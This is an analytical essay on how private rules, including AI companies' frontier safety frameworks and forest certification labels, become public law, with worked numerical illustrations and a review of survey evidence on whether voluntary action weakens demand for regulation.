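# When AI companies' own safety frameworks become the model for public law

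## How a private rule becomes public law, and how to judge the result

An AI company's safety framework sets out how it will test for, limit and respond to severe risks from its most capable models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. The leading companies began writing these frameworks in 2023, when no law required them. In September 2025, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires every large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The act counts a company as a frontier developer if it trains a general AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and as a large one if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million.

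In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators said that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The act can therefore be described as holding every large developer to what only some of them did before, and penalizing companies for breaking promises they could previously drop. It can also be described as settling for what the companies had already chosen to do, when stronger proposals were under consideration.

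The same dispute can arise whenever a public body makes law by copying, citing or building on a privately written rule, plan or text, called a template here. Governments used templates for timber, fish, food, bank capital and consumer privacy well before they used them for AI.

### Private rules, floors and ceilings

Templates come in several forms. A private standard is a rule that companies, trade associations or non-profits write and run. It has no legal force of its own, but a supplier whose biggest customers all insist on it has little choice about following it. A certification scheme is a private standard with inspectors and a label that buyers can recognise. A model bill is a draft law that an interest group offers to many legislatures at once.

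Once a template has become law, it matters a great deal whether other authorities may set stricter rules. They may exceed a regulatory floor, which is a legal minimum, but not a regulatory ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions, a non-profit that works on public health law, gives the US Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. Under the Act, states may not adopt weaker pollution standards than the federal ones, but they may adopt more protective ones, and have done so.

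*Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee, 2007) argues that a regulatory floor leaves other legislatures, agencies and courts free to act if the original rule turns out weak or out of date, while a ceiling leaves the whole decision to one institution at one moment and can freeze regulation there. Supporters of ceilings reply that they want a single settled rule because manufacturers can plan around it.

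Ceilings work through preemption, in which a higher-level law cancels or bars lower-level laws on the same subject. A floor also preempts, but only weaker rules. For the United States, *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) distinguishes express preemption, which is written explicitly in the federal statute, from implied preemption, which courts infer from the statute's structure and purpose. A federal law with no preemption clause can still displace state law if, for instance, a court finds the federal scheme so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states. The same act can also be a floor for one authority and a ceiling for another. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties, but not other states, from writing new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

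In political preemption, voluntary action or a weak law reduces demand for a stricter law, so nobody passes one, although nothing legally prevents it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that firms can deliberately use modest private rules to achieve this. Private rules don't always have this effect. In a study for the World Bank, Henson describes private food safety standards that developed alongside public food rules that were also becoming stricter.

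### Five routes into law

The simplest way for a private rule to become law is for legislators to copy its wording or structure. Model bills are written to be copied, but a company's proposal can be used the same way. While several US states were debating their AI bills, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a short transparency framework and recommended it to state, federal and international legislators. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared that proposal with six state bills and found that they shared core duties to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks.

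Resemblance is weak evidence of copying, though. CSIS attributes the overlap to "coevolution": many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on all these texts between 2023 and 2025, and the 10^26 threshold came from a presidential order. Governments also copy one another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. A practice that began inside companies can therefore reach a legislature that never dealt with them.

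A regulator can also cite a private standard instead of reprinting it. For telecommunications and electronic products, European Union directives on the CE mark cite ISO 9000, an international family of quality-management standards. A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU rules. Citing a standard saves drafting, but the standard's owner may later revise it, and the regulator then has to decide whether the law should adopt the revision.

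Under deemed compliance, the law sets its own duty and treats compliance with a named outside standard as meeting it. SB 53 does this on a small scale. A developer meets its duty to publish a transparency report if it puts the required facts about a new model in its system card, the technical report that companies already issue with a release. The act also lets the state's emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Without such a condition, deemed compliance lowers the duty to whatever the outside standard requires.

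The most important route for AI is management-based regulation, which requires each firm to write and follow its own risk plan but does not prescribe what the plan must achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes it from the alternatives by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Management-based rules apply when the firm plans, technology rules prescribe equipment or steps while it acts, and performance rules limit the resulting harm. Management-based rules suit cases where the regulator cannot easily measure the harm and where firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technical rule fits them all. Frontier AI plausibly meets both conditions, since a catastrophe cannot be measured before it happens and safety methods go out of date quickly.

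Such laws vary in how much they require. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to analyse their use of the chemicals and to have a state-authorised planner certify their plans for reducing it. But, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, it does not require firms to carry out the plans, and the public cannot read them. The federal rules for food safety plans are more demanding, as is SB 53, which requires developers to publish their frameworks and follow them.

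Government purchasing is the fifth route. When an agency buys only goods that meet a private standard, anyone who wants the contract must meet it too, without any new law for the rest of the market. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119* (2016) directed US federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" in both purchasing and regulation, instead of standards the government had written for itself, unless that was unlawful or impractical. An agency that departed from the rule had to report why.

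The circular also shows what a government may reasonably expect of a private rule-maker. The body that writes a voluntary consensus standard must be open to interested parties, prevent any single interest from dominating, and offer due process and appeals. A safety framework that one company writes for itself meets none of these conditions. The circular does let agencies use other standards when no consensus standard would work. It binds only the executive branch, and a legislature that builds on a company's framework faces no comparable test.

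### Two baselines

Whether a template has raised the minimum standard depends on what it is compared with. It can be compared with what firms did before the law, or with the stricter rule that legislators had before them, or were likely to adopt, when they chose the template.

Suppose an industry has six companies. Four of them already write a safety framework, publish it, test each model before release and report serious incidents. The other two only test. Legislators are considering a bill that would require those four measures from all six companies, along with a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing any model above a stated level of risk. They drop the bill and instead pass a law requiring only the four measures that four of the companies already take.

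| | Each of four leaders | Each of two laggards | Industry total | Lowest firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any law | 4 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Law based on the template | 4 | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Stricter bill | 6 | 6 | 36 | 6 |

The law improves on prior practice but falls short of the stricter bill. It adds six measures across the industry and raises the lowest firm from one to four, although only the two firms furthest behind have to change anything. Under the stricter bill, the industry total would have been twelve measures higher, and the lowest firm would have ended at six instead of four.

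If legislators had held out for the stricter bill, it might have failed. Suppose it would have passed with probability *p*, and that failure would have meant no law at all. The expected industry total from holding out is then 18 + 18*p*, which exceeds the template's 24 when *p* is above one third. The expected figure for the lowest firm is 1 + 5*p*, which exceeds the template's 4 only when *p* is above three fifths. Between one third and three fifths, the template is better for the lowest firm but worse for the industry as a whole. People who agree on all these figures could still disagree about the law, because the lowest firm's figure matters most if the main danger is one careless company, but a law that leaves the leading companies where they were does not address the main danger if they have the most dangerous models.

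Real cases complicate the arithmetic in several ways:

- Measures are not equal in value. An independent audit may be worth more than three publications, and a laggard can meet a duty to publish a framework with a thin one.
- Voluntary practice can slip. If two of the four leaders would have fallen back to a single measure without a law, the no-law total would have been 12, and the template's gain doubles from six to twelve.
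- A shortfall against the stricter bill may be temporary. Under a floor, another state can enact the two missing measures next year. Under a ceiling they have to wait for the authority that set it.

Choosing the stricter alternative requires care, because almost any law looks weak beside an ambitious enough bill. The best evidence of which alternatives were realistic is usually in the legislative record. For SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from the month the bill became law, lists what legislators removed to meet opponents' concerns, including independent audits starting in 2030. The audits count as a real alternative because they had been in the bill's text. It is much less clear whether a bill that kept them would have become law, since Newsom had vetoed a broader AI safety bill the year before.

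### Why lawmakers borrow industry text, and what comes with it

The usual reason for relying on firms' own rules is that firms tend to know more than regulators about their own risks and how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to see rules as reasonable, and so to follow them, when their own firm wrote them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly assume that frontier AI developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, while regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

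Borrowing also saves drafting work, since the text already exists, and lets lawmakers answer the objection that a rule is unworkable by pointing to firms that already follow it. Above all, it reduces opposition. In a comparison that runs to June 2026, CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Illinois is a partial exception because its bill kept a duty to use outside evaluators.

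A law that copies a company's safety framework also takes on the interests of the company that wrote it. A food company has good reason to keep its products safe, but Coglianese and Lazer treat the overlap between private incentives and public goals as incomplete, which is why regulation exists. Schuett and colleagues assume that AI developers have both superior knowledge and misaligned incentives, so the people best able to write the rules also have reasons to make them lenient. Adopting the companies' frameworks is only the first step in the approach they recommend, in which policymakers start with broad principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how companies apply them, urgently build public expertise, and move towards specific rules over time.

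Legislators who borrow from a company's text can also copy its omissions, which are easy to miss without a second text to compare. CSIS found that Anthropic's proposal lacked measures to protect model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a stolen model, although every other text in its comparison had some kind of security measures. SB 53 does cover the security of weights, so legislators can also fill gaps in the texts they borrow from.

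Companies may support a good law, but their support is weak evidence of how strict it is. Those that already follow the law's template have paid most of the cost of complying, so the new expense falls mainly on their competitors. A modest law can also become the reference point for the next legislature. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have had such a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills moved quickly towards it.

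Evidence from environmental policy gives some reason to be cautious about relying on firms' own plans long term. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded that such strategies can bring improvements, but that these are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for the strategies to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

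## Does voluntary action weaken the demand for law? A model and a set of experiments

If firms' own measures bring only modest improvements, the people who bear the harm have a reason to seek a law. But winning one takes money and years of work, and firms can take advantage of that. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model a campaign for regulation the way economists model a new competitor entering a market. Citizens "enter" politics only if they expect to gain more from a law than they spend on winning it. A firm that sees a campaign coming can first make voluntary improvements just large enough that the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the money and effort of campaigning. The firm keeps citizens out of politics by making them better off, whereas established companies usually keep competitors out by making entry unprofitable.

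### What it costs to keep citizens at home

The numbers in this illustration are made up, not taken from the paper. A law would require a firm to clean up 8 units of pollution, and each unit cleaned up is worth 10 to a group of citizens who could organise. The law would bring them 80, but they would have to spend 30 to win it, which leaves 50. If the firm voluntarily cleans up 5 units, they get the same 50 without a campaign, so they don't organise. Cleaning up *x* units costs the firm *x*²/2, so it pays 12.5 instead of the 32 it would pay under the law.

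| | Law (8 units) | Voluntary deal (5 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to organised citizens | 80 | 50 |
| Cost of their campaign | 30 | 0 |
| Cost to the firm | 32 | 12.5 |
| Total for citizens and firm | 18 | 37.5 |

The voluntary deal leaves the citizens and the firm 19.5 better off in total than the law would, and the firm gets all of that gain because the citizens end up with 50 either way. The gain comes entirely from avoiding the campaign. The 3 units of clean-up that the firm leaves undone would have been worth 30 to the citizens and cost the firm 19.5. If a legislator took up the bill unprompted and nobody had to spend the 30 on a campaign, the law would therefore be better by 10.5, with a combined gain of 48 compared with 37.5 under the deal.

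Other people may also benefit from the clean-up but have no means of organising. If these outsiders value each unit at *v*, the law gives them 8*v* and the voluntary deal gives them 5*v*. The law is better overall when the difference, 3*v*, is more than 19.5, so when *v* is above 6.5. Below that, the voluntary deal is better even counting the outsiders. The firm has no reason to find out whether *v* is above 6.5, since the outsiders cannot threaten it with a campaign. So when a harm falls mostly on unorganised people, a voluntary deal can be bad for society even though everyone who took part in it is content. Catastrophic AI risk is plausibly such a harm. Most people whom an engineered pandemic would kill belong to no group that lobbies on AI, and many live in countries with no say over the developer.

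Maxwell and colleagues derive conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. A firm volunteers only if doing so is cheaper than facing the law, and citizens accept this without campaigning only if they do at least as well as they would by campaigning. The result covers everyone inside the bargain but not outsiders, and it relies on a credible threat. In the illustration, the firm must offer 8 − *c*/10 units, where *c* is the cost of a campaign, so it offers 7 units if a campaign costs 10, 2 units if it costs 60, and none if it costs 80 or more.

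Firms should therefore do more voluntarily where citizens can organise more easily. Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on toxic chemical releases, using conservation group membership as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases as membership rose. This is decent evidence that firms respond to political pressure, but weaker evidence for preemption, because a growing conservation group can also embarrass a company or take it to court, and a fall in releases does not show that a law would otherwise have passed.

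The bargain also depends on the firm delivering what it promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that AI developers made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights without saying so would also have scored zero. Still, citizens who cannot check whether a firm kept its promise cannot know whether they were right to stay home. If the firm in the illustration delivered only half of its 5 units, they would end up with 25 and would have done better by campaigning.

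The firm also has to act before the citizens organise. Once they have spent their 30, they compare a law worth 80 with a deal worth 50, and 5 units will no longer satisfy them. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models this kind of contest over time, with activists who can boycott a firm and a regulator who can impose a rule. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Who benefits depends on whether a regulator is ready to act. Without one, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and the activists gain at the firms' expense. With an active regulator, firms regulate themselves to prevent public rules, and private pressure and self-regulation then help the firms and hurt the activists. Whether a pledge is a concession or a way of stalling therefore depends on how close the country was to passing a law.

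### Asking voters, activists and officials

All of this assumes that people want a law less when firms act on their own. Malhotra and colleagues tested this in survey experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules. The activists included 2,374 people with ties to the Audubon Society, a US bird conservation group, who completed the survey in late 2013. The researchers also recruited activists by emailing 10,710 people who had signed an online petition on climate change, and 1,722 of them (16%) clicked through.

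*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reproduces the questions in full. They covered six issues. On each one, respondents read arguments for and against a strict law and said whether the government should adopt it. They then answered again, supposing first that every company in the industry was taking a voluntary step, and then that only half were. The step was either "deep" or "shallow".

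| Issue | Strict law | Shallow step | Deep step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | No fishing in 20% of its waters | No fishing in 40% |
| New cars | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 | At least 50 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonicotinoid insecticides, which can harm bees | Ban | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to growers of crops that attract bees |
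| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines where birds are at risk | Ban | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer |

Malhotra and colleagues based the levels on existing rules and industry practice, and some of the shallow steps were very small. For example, federal rules already required new cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020, though the voluntary standard of 40 would have applied to every car rather than to the average.

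Even modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want the stricter law, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined. Malhotra (2019) then simulated the contest between supporters and opponents of regulation. Supporters won in 68% of cases when there was no voluntary action, 16% when the whole industry took only the shallow step, and 4% when it took the deep step. Steps by half of the industry made little difference. An industry could thus get most of the political protection by taking the shallow step together. Malhotra concluded that industry-wide greenwashing may work, and that this may make it more important for outside bodies to audit companies and publish their findings.

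The percentages describe simulated contests, not the share of respondents who changed their minds. When two sides are close, a small shift in opinion can reverse the outcome of many contests. The wording probably contributed to the results too, because respondents had to assume that the companies would keep their word, and they answered nearly the same question three times in a row, with the voluntary step as the only new information.

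Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They ran two studies of how public support for mandating a practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, changes after companies adopt it themselves. People might see the problem as solved, or a company's decision might alert them to a problem that needed regulation. Company announcements could raise support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political orientation. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements in public information campaigns.

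The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require everyone to do what some companies were already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went well beyond what companies had volunteered. People may reasonably think both that if McDonald's can manage without eggs from caged hens then everyone can, and that an industry that labels genetically modified food does not need a ban on it. If both effects are real, voluntary action makes it easier to pass a law based on what companies already do and harder to pass a stricter one. In the six-company example, it would help bring the laggards up to four measures but make the other two less likely.

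### How large is the effect?

Kim, Macey and Underhill's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) gives reason to doubt that companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) commitments have a large effect on public support for regulation in either direction. It reports two experiments with more than 2,800 participants in total, chosen to be representative of the US population. The experiments used real company promises, whereas Malhotra and colleagues used hypothetical ones.

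In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and some learned that the company supported or opposed a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles. The pledges improved people's view of the company's morality and credibility, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill and did not make Coca-Cola's stance on it more persuasive.

Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment to give voluntary action a good chance of weakening support for regulation. They chose neonicotinoid insecticides because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest drop in support on that issue. They told participants about Walmart's voluntary efforts, added an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone arguments against regulation. Support for regulation instead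 rose, by about 3 points out of 100 when they compared separate groups and by about 5 when they compared the same people before and after. Participants' other answers suggest why the change was small. Those who read about Walmart thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for a law, but they also thought the problem was already on its way to being fixed, which was associated with less.

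Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies, though, and Malhotra and colleagues had found strong effects only when a whole industry acted. The better test is therefore Kim and colleagues' repeat of the whole-industry scenario in their second experiment. Across all participants they found no effect. Among those who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100. This seriously challenges the original result for the general public. But Kim and colleagues did not survey activists or officials, and they say we can learn little from their studies about whether voluntary efforts help firms to lobby regulators or persuade activists to target companies instead of governments. Activists and officials matter most in the model, where the firm needs to satisfy only the citizens who might pay for a campaign.

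Where voluntary action does reduce demand for a law, exposing that action as hollow may not restore the demand. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss citizens. Some read about voluntary efforts by retailers to cut plastic waste or by car importers to sell cleaner cars, and others read the same text followed by an accusation of greenwashing. The accusation made people think less of the companies' efforts but barely changed their support for new laws. Kolcava attributes this partly to people already holding firm views on such familiar topics. He concludes that organised pressure, such as petitions and campaigns, is a more reliable check on companies than shifts in public opinion.

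It is hard to know how much of this carries over to AI. Most of the environmental questions concerned bans on products, while the stricter alternatives in AI law have mostly been additions to the companies' own practices, such as independent audits. People who think recycled plastic makes a ban unnecessary may not think a published safety framework makes an audit unnecessary. But Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when nearly all companies take the same modest step, which is easier in AI because few companies train frontier models. Survey respondents also react to a short text within minutes, whereas the delay in Egorov and Harstad's model builds up over years.

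Existing surveys on AI show support for public regulation, but they don't test whether voluntary action weakens it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, people evaluated competing approaches to regulating AI and generally preferred public governance to private self-regulation. In the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, US voters favoured required government review of the most capable models over voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards over company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The public clearly still wants law after several years of voluntary frameworks. But neither survey compared people who had heard about the frameworks with people who had not, so support might have been higher still without them.

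### When firms want the law

Some firms volunteer for the opposite reason, to bring about tougher regulation. Dana and Nadler, citing the economist Vincenzo Denicolò, note that a firm may adopt stricter and costlier measures than the law requires because the resulting regulation would raise its rivals' costs by more than its own.

This motive does not necessarily lead a firm to support a strict law. In the illustration, suppose a leading firm already cleans up 5 units and its competitor cleans up none. A law requiring 5 units costs the leader nothing extra and the competitor 12.5, and the leader wins some of the competitor's customers. A law requiring 8 units costs each firm 19.5 more than the 5-unit law. The leader would prefer the stricter law only if it gained more from the competitor's extra costs than the competitor lost, which is unlikely, so its best outcome is a law that matches its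 current practice.

A leader with a cheaper cleanup method may want the law to require more cleanup. If cleanup costs the leader a quarter of what it costs the competitor, moving from 5 units to 8 costs the leader about 4.9 and the competitor 19.5. The leader then comes out ahead if it gains more than a quarter of the competitor's extra cost. An AI company that lobbies for a bill based on its own framework may be trying to bind its competitors, to prevent a stricter law, or both.

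Maxwell's *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* explains why firms with low compliance costs also have a reason to hide them. A firm that does a lot voluntarily makes regulation less likely, but it also reveals that compliance is cheap for it, and regulators may then enforce any eventual law on it more strictly. A firm that does as little as the others makes regulation more likely but keeps its chance of lenient treatment. Some of the most capable firms will choose to do as little as the others, and legislators who judge what is feasible by the best current practice will then set the minimum lower than they could.

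## Rival labels for timber and fish, and what governments did with them

In forestry and fishing, governments had less need to guess how strict a rule firms could meet. From the 1990s on, rival organisations wrote standards for the same activity, some stricter than others, and each had firms working under it at the same time. A government that wanted to borrow a private standard could compare them, and products certified to a stricter standard than the one it chose were often already on sale.

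### Who controls the forest labels

In 1992, governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a binding forest convention. *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) recounts how leading environmental groups then turned to eco-labels, hoping these would do more for forests than governments had. In 1993 they joined with timber traders and community organisations to found the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC).

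FSC sets broad principles for forest management, and national or regional groups turn them into detailed rules. Independent inspectors check each forest against those rules. A separate system, called chain of custody, tracks certified wood through sawmills and factories so that the final product can carry the label.

The founders did not want timber companies to control the organisation, so they gave business members only a quarter of the votes. Since the mid-1990s, members have voted in three chambers (environmental, social and economic), each with a third of the votes. This gave companies more influence, but no chamber can rewrite the rules without support from another.

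Industry responded with its own labels. The American Forest & Paper Association, which represents large US timber and paper companies, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994. In its first years, companies reported on their own compliance, and outside audits were optional. The association required its members to participate, so most of the large companies moved together. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found this pattern the most effective at weakening demand for a stricter law.

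In Europe the opposition came largely from families with small woodlands, who thought FSC was costly and designed for big estates. Their associations founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. PEFC endorses national schemes that meet its general requirements and leaves the detailed forest rules to them. SFI joined it in 2005.

| | FSC | SFI | PEFC |
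|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Environmental groups, with traders and community organisations | US timber and paper trade association | European forest owners' associations |
| Who writes the forest rules | National and regional groups, under global principles | SFI, for the United States and Canada | National schemes, which PEFC endorses |
| Who can change them | Members voting in three equal chambers | The trade association until 2007, then the board of a separate non-profit | National schemes, within limits that PEFC's members set |

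*Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) follows the contest between FSC and its rivals in British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. It attributes the different outcomes to how much producers depended on foreign customers, how the forest industry and landowners were organised, and how prominent forestry had been in public debate. An exporter whose European customers were under pressure from campaigners had a strong reason to accept FSC, while a family selling logs to the local sawmill had almost none.

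### Did the rivals pull each other up?

Researchers disagreed for years about whether this competition was raising standards or starting a race to the bottom. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) argue in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* that much of the disagreement came from different meanings of "strict". A standard's scope is the range of issues it covers, its prescriptiveness is the extent to which it sets mandatory requirements on those issues, and its settings are the levels it demands. For logging beside streams, scope is whether the standard has any rule, prescriptiveness is whether companies must follow a specific one, and settings are how wide the protected strip must be.

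One study compared FSC's US standard with SFI's from 2008 to 2016 on 48 social and environmental issues taken from a US Green Building Council report. For each issue, it coded whether a standard addressed it and how prescriptive the requirement was. It compared most settings only qualitatively, because a limit on the size of clear-cuts and a rule about wages can't be added together.

The two standards covered nearly the same issues throughout, and their scope barely changed, though both began to address carbon emissions in 2010. SFI's text often resembled FSC's but lacked the mandatory thresholds that cost companies money. Both standards became more prescriptive, FSC more so than SFI, a pattern that Judge-Lord and colleagues call "upwardly divergent". FSC's new requirements were also more likely than SFI's to impose costs on firms, and many of SFI's may have benefited them.

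| Issue | FSC's US standard | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Turning forest into other land | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally mapped for conservation, with some restoration | Support for conservation programmes |
| Indigenous peoples' rights | Free, prior and informed consent | Written policy that commits the company to respect rights |
| Workers' right to organise | Freedom to associate, and a way to resolve disputes | Obey the law and train staff on workers' rights |

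SFI was improving on its own past while falling further behind FSC, so the two baselines from the six-company example lead to opposite conclusions about it. A buyer who only counted the issues covered would have thought the two labels nearly equivalent. The coding covers written rules but not how rigorously auditors enforced them. It also starts fourteen years after SFI's launch, so it misses any early catching-up.

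### Certificates as a condition of logging

In the 1990s Guatemala began to grant logging concessions, many to local communities, in part of the Maya Biosphere Reserve, a large protected forest in the north of the country. The state legally required concession holders to obtain FSC certification within three years of signing and to keep it. It therefore relied on FSC's inspectors as well as its rules, in a region where it had few inspectors of its own.

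Deforestation in the active community concessions has stayed far below the rate in some of the reserve's national parks, where ranchers have cleared large areas. The concessions also gave communities the legal right to the timber and a reason to keep ranchers out, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the certificate.

Under its 1996 forest law, Bolivia accepted an independent certificate in place of the audits it otherwise required of logging operations every five years. This arrangement, called deemed compliance, gave companies a reason to certify beyond any premium from foreign buyers. By the mid-2000s Bolivia had about two million hectares of certified natural forest, more than any other tropical country. Foreign aid and export demand also contributed to that total.

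In both countries the borrowed standard was probably stricter than anything the state could have enforced alone. Neither country had a large domestic industry promoting a competing label. Richer timber countries did, and their governments had to decide which labels counted.

### Britain publishes its pass mark

In July 2000 the UK government announced a policy on buying timber for its own use. Suppliers to central government had to show that their timber was legal, and departments gave preference to bids that also offered sustainable timber. Certificates were the easiest evidence, so officials needed a way to judge them. They hired two consultancies, ProForest and ERM, to write criteria and apply them. According to *Expert advice*, an article in the timber trade magazine TTJ, the five schemes being assessed commented on the drafts, as did the UK Timber Trade Federation and the environmental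 group WWF UK.

The environment department, Defra, announced the results in November 2004. The assessors gave a scheme 0 for each criterion it did not address adequately, 1 for each it addressed partly and 2 for each it addressed acceptably. To count as evidence of legality, a scheme needed at least 1 on every legality criterion. To count as evidence of sustainability, it needed at least 1 on every sustainability criterion and 75% of the total possible score.

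Suppose there were ten criteria for sustainability, with a maximum score of 20 and a pass mark of 15. A scheme that partly met all ten would score 10 and fail. A scheme with nine perfect scores and one zero would score 18 but also fail, because a zero on any criterion ruled a scheme out.

All five schemes passed for legality, but only FSC and the Canadian Standards Association's scheme passed for sustainability. PEFC and the Malaysian Timber Certification Council had not involved enough of the interested parties in writing their standards, and PEFC also consulted too little and published too little about its certification process. SFI's forests met the sustainability test, but its label failed because it did not reveal how much uncertified wood a product contained, and the government wanted at least 70% from sustainable sources. Elliot Morley, the environment minister, said the failing schemes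 were very close to passing and gave everyone six months before departments began to distinguish between them.

PEFC and SFI revised their rules, and the British government accepted both schemes. The journalist Sam Bond reported that PEFC now required more transparency and wider involvement, while SFI introduced a tracking system that showed the percentage of certified wood. Britain put PEFC on probation until its national bodies had adopted the changes. Publishing a pass mark and the reasons for each failure had led two large schemes to make concrete changes within about a year.

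However, none of the changes Bond lists tightened a limit on logging. The assessors worked from documents and discussions with the schemes and did not check results in the forest. The criteria also left out forest-related social issues, because the government believed procurement law did not allow them in contracts. FSC's stronger protections for workers and indigenous peoples therefore did not count in the 2004 scoring. Britain added social criteria in later editions. A commentary in TTJ argued that the results made sense only in light of the British political climate, which had heavily influenced the criteria.

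Accepting the easier labels weakened the requirements but could lead more suppliers to adopt a label. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a strict label requires five measures in each forest and a revised rival requires three. If the government accepts only the strict label, a share *p* of its suppliers adopt it, and the rest sell elsewhere and adopt no measures. The average is 5*p* measures per supplier. If the government accepts both, every supplier takes the easier label and the average is 3. Accepting the strict label alone gives a higher average only when *p* is above 60%. Morley made a similar argument for accepting four schemes, saying that it greatly improved the prospect of competitive bids for legal and sustainable timber.

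Once both labels qualify, a scheme gains nothing in this market from exceeding the pass mark, so further improvement depends on the government raising it. Britain has kept reviewing the schemes. *Timber Procurement Policy (TPP)*, the government's current guidance, lists FSC, PEFC and the domestic scheme Grown in Britain as approved after a review in 2024 and 2025 in which all three scored highly.

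A government that approves an umbrella body also has to trust that body's judgement of its members. Preferred by Nature, a non-profit that certifies forests, reported that a later British review still accepted the Malaysian scheme only as proof of legality. The same review decided to stop individually assessing national schemes endorsed by the umbrella body PEFC. PEFC had endorsed the Malaysian scheme in 2009, so Britain would no longer separately examine a scheme that it had repeatedly found short of its sustainability test.

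### Governors against a building credit

In the United States the dispute centred on the one point available for wood in LEED, a building rating scheme run by a private non-profit, the US Green Building Council. Many public bodies required LEED ratings for new offices and schools, and only FSC wood earned the point. The council proposed replacing that rule with published benchmarks that any forest label could try to meet, but the proposal did not win the required majority in a 2010 vote of the council's members.

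SFI's supporters then turned to state governments. In December 2011 Governor Paul LePage of Maine ordered that new state buildings use only green building standards that gave equal credit to several forest labels, including SFI and FSC. Georgia's governor issued a similar order in 2012 and Alabama's in 2013. The orders did not mention LEED, but they excluded it from state construction as long as it favoured FSC.

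The governors presented the orders as fair to local landowners, most of whom did not have FSC certificates. The orders set no forest management standard that labels had to meet, so SFI did not have to do anything in return for equal treatment. In 2016 the council began a trial that let wood with other labels earn credit, provided that all the wood in a building came from legal sources.

The British and American cases suggest that weaker schemes improve when an outside body publishes criteria for them to meet. Without such criteria, buyers and governments can choose the label that costs their suppliers least.

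### The EU treats certificates as evidence

The European Union set its own rule instead of choosing among the labels. Its Timber Regulation, which applied from 2013, banned illegally harvested timber and required importers to assess the risk that their timber was illegal. Importers could use a certificate as evidence in that assessment, but only official documents, such as the export licences that Indonesia issues under an agreement with the EU, counted as proof that timber was legal.

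The EU Deforestation Regulation of 2023 keeps that approach and extends it to cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya. Companies must show that their goods are legal and do not come from land deforested after 2020, and must give the coordinates of the plots the goods came from. They may use information from certification schemes when assessing risk, but remain responsible for the result. By contrast, companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models can rely on their adherence to show that they meet their legal duties.

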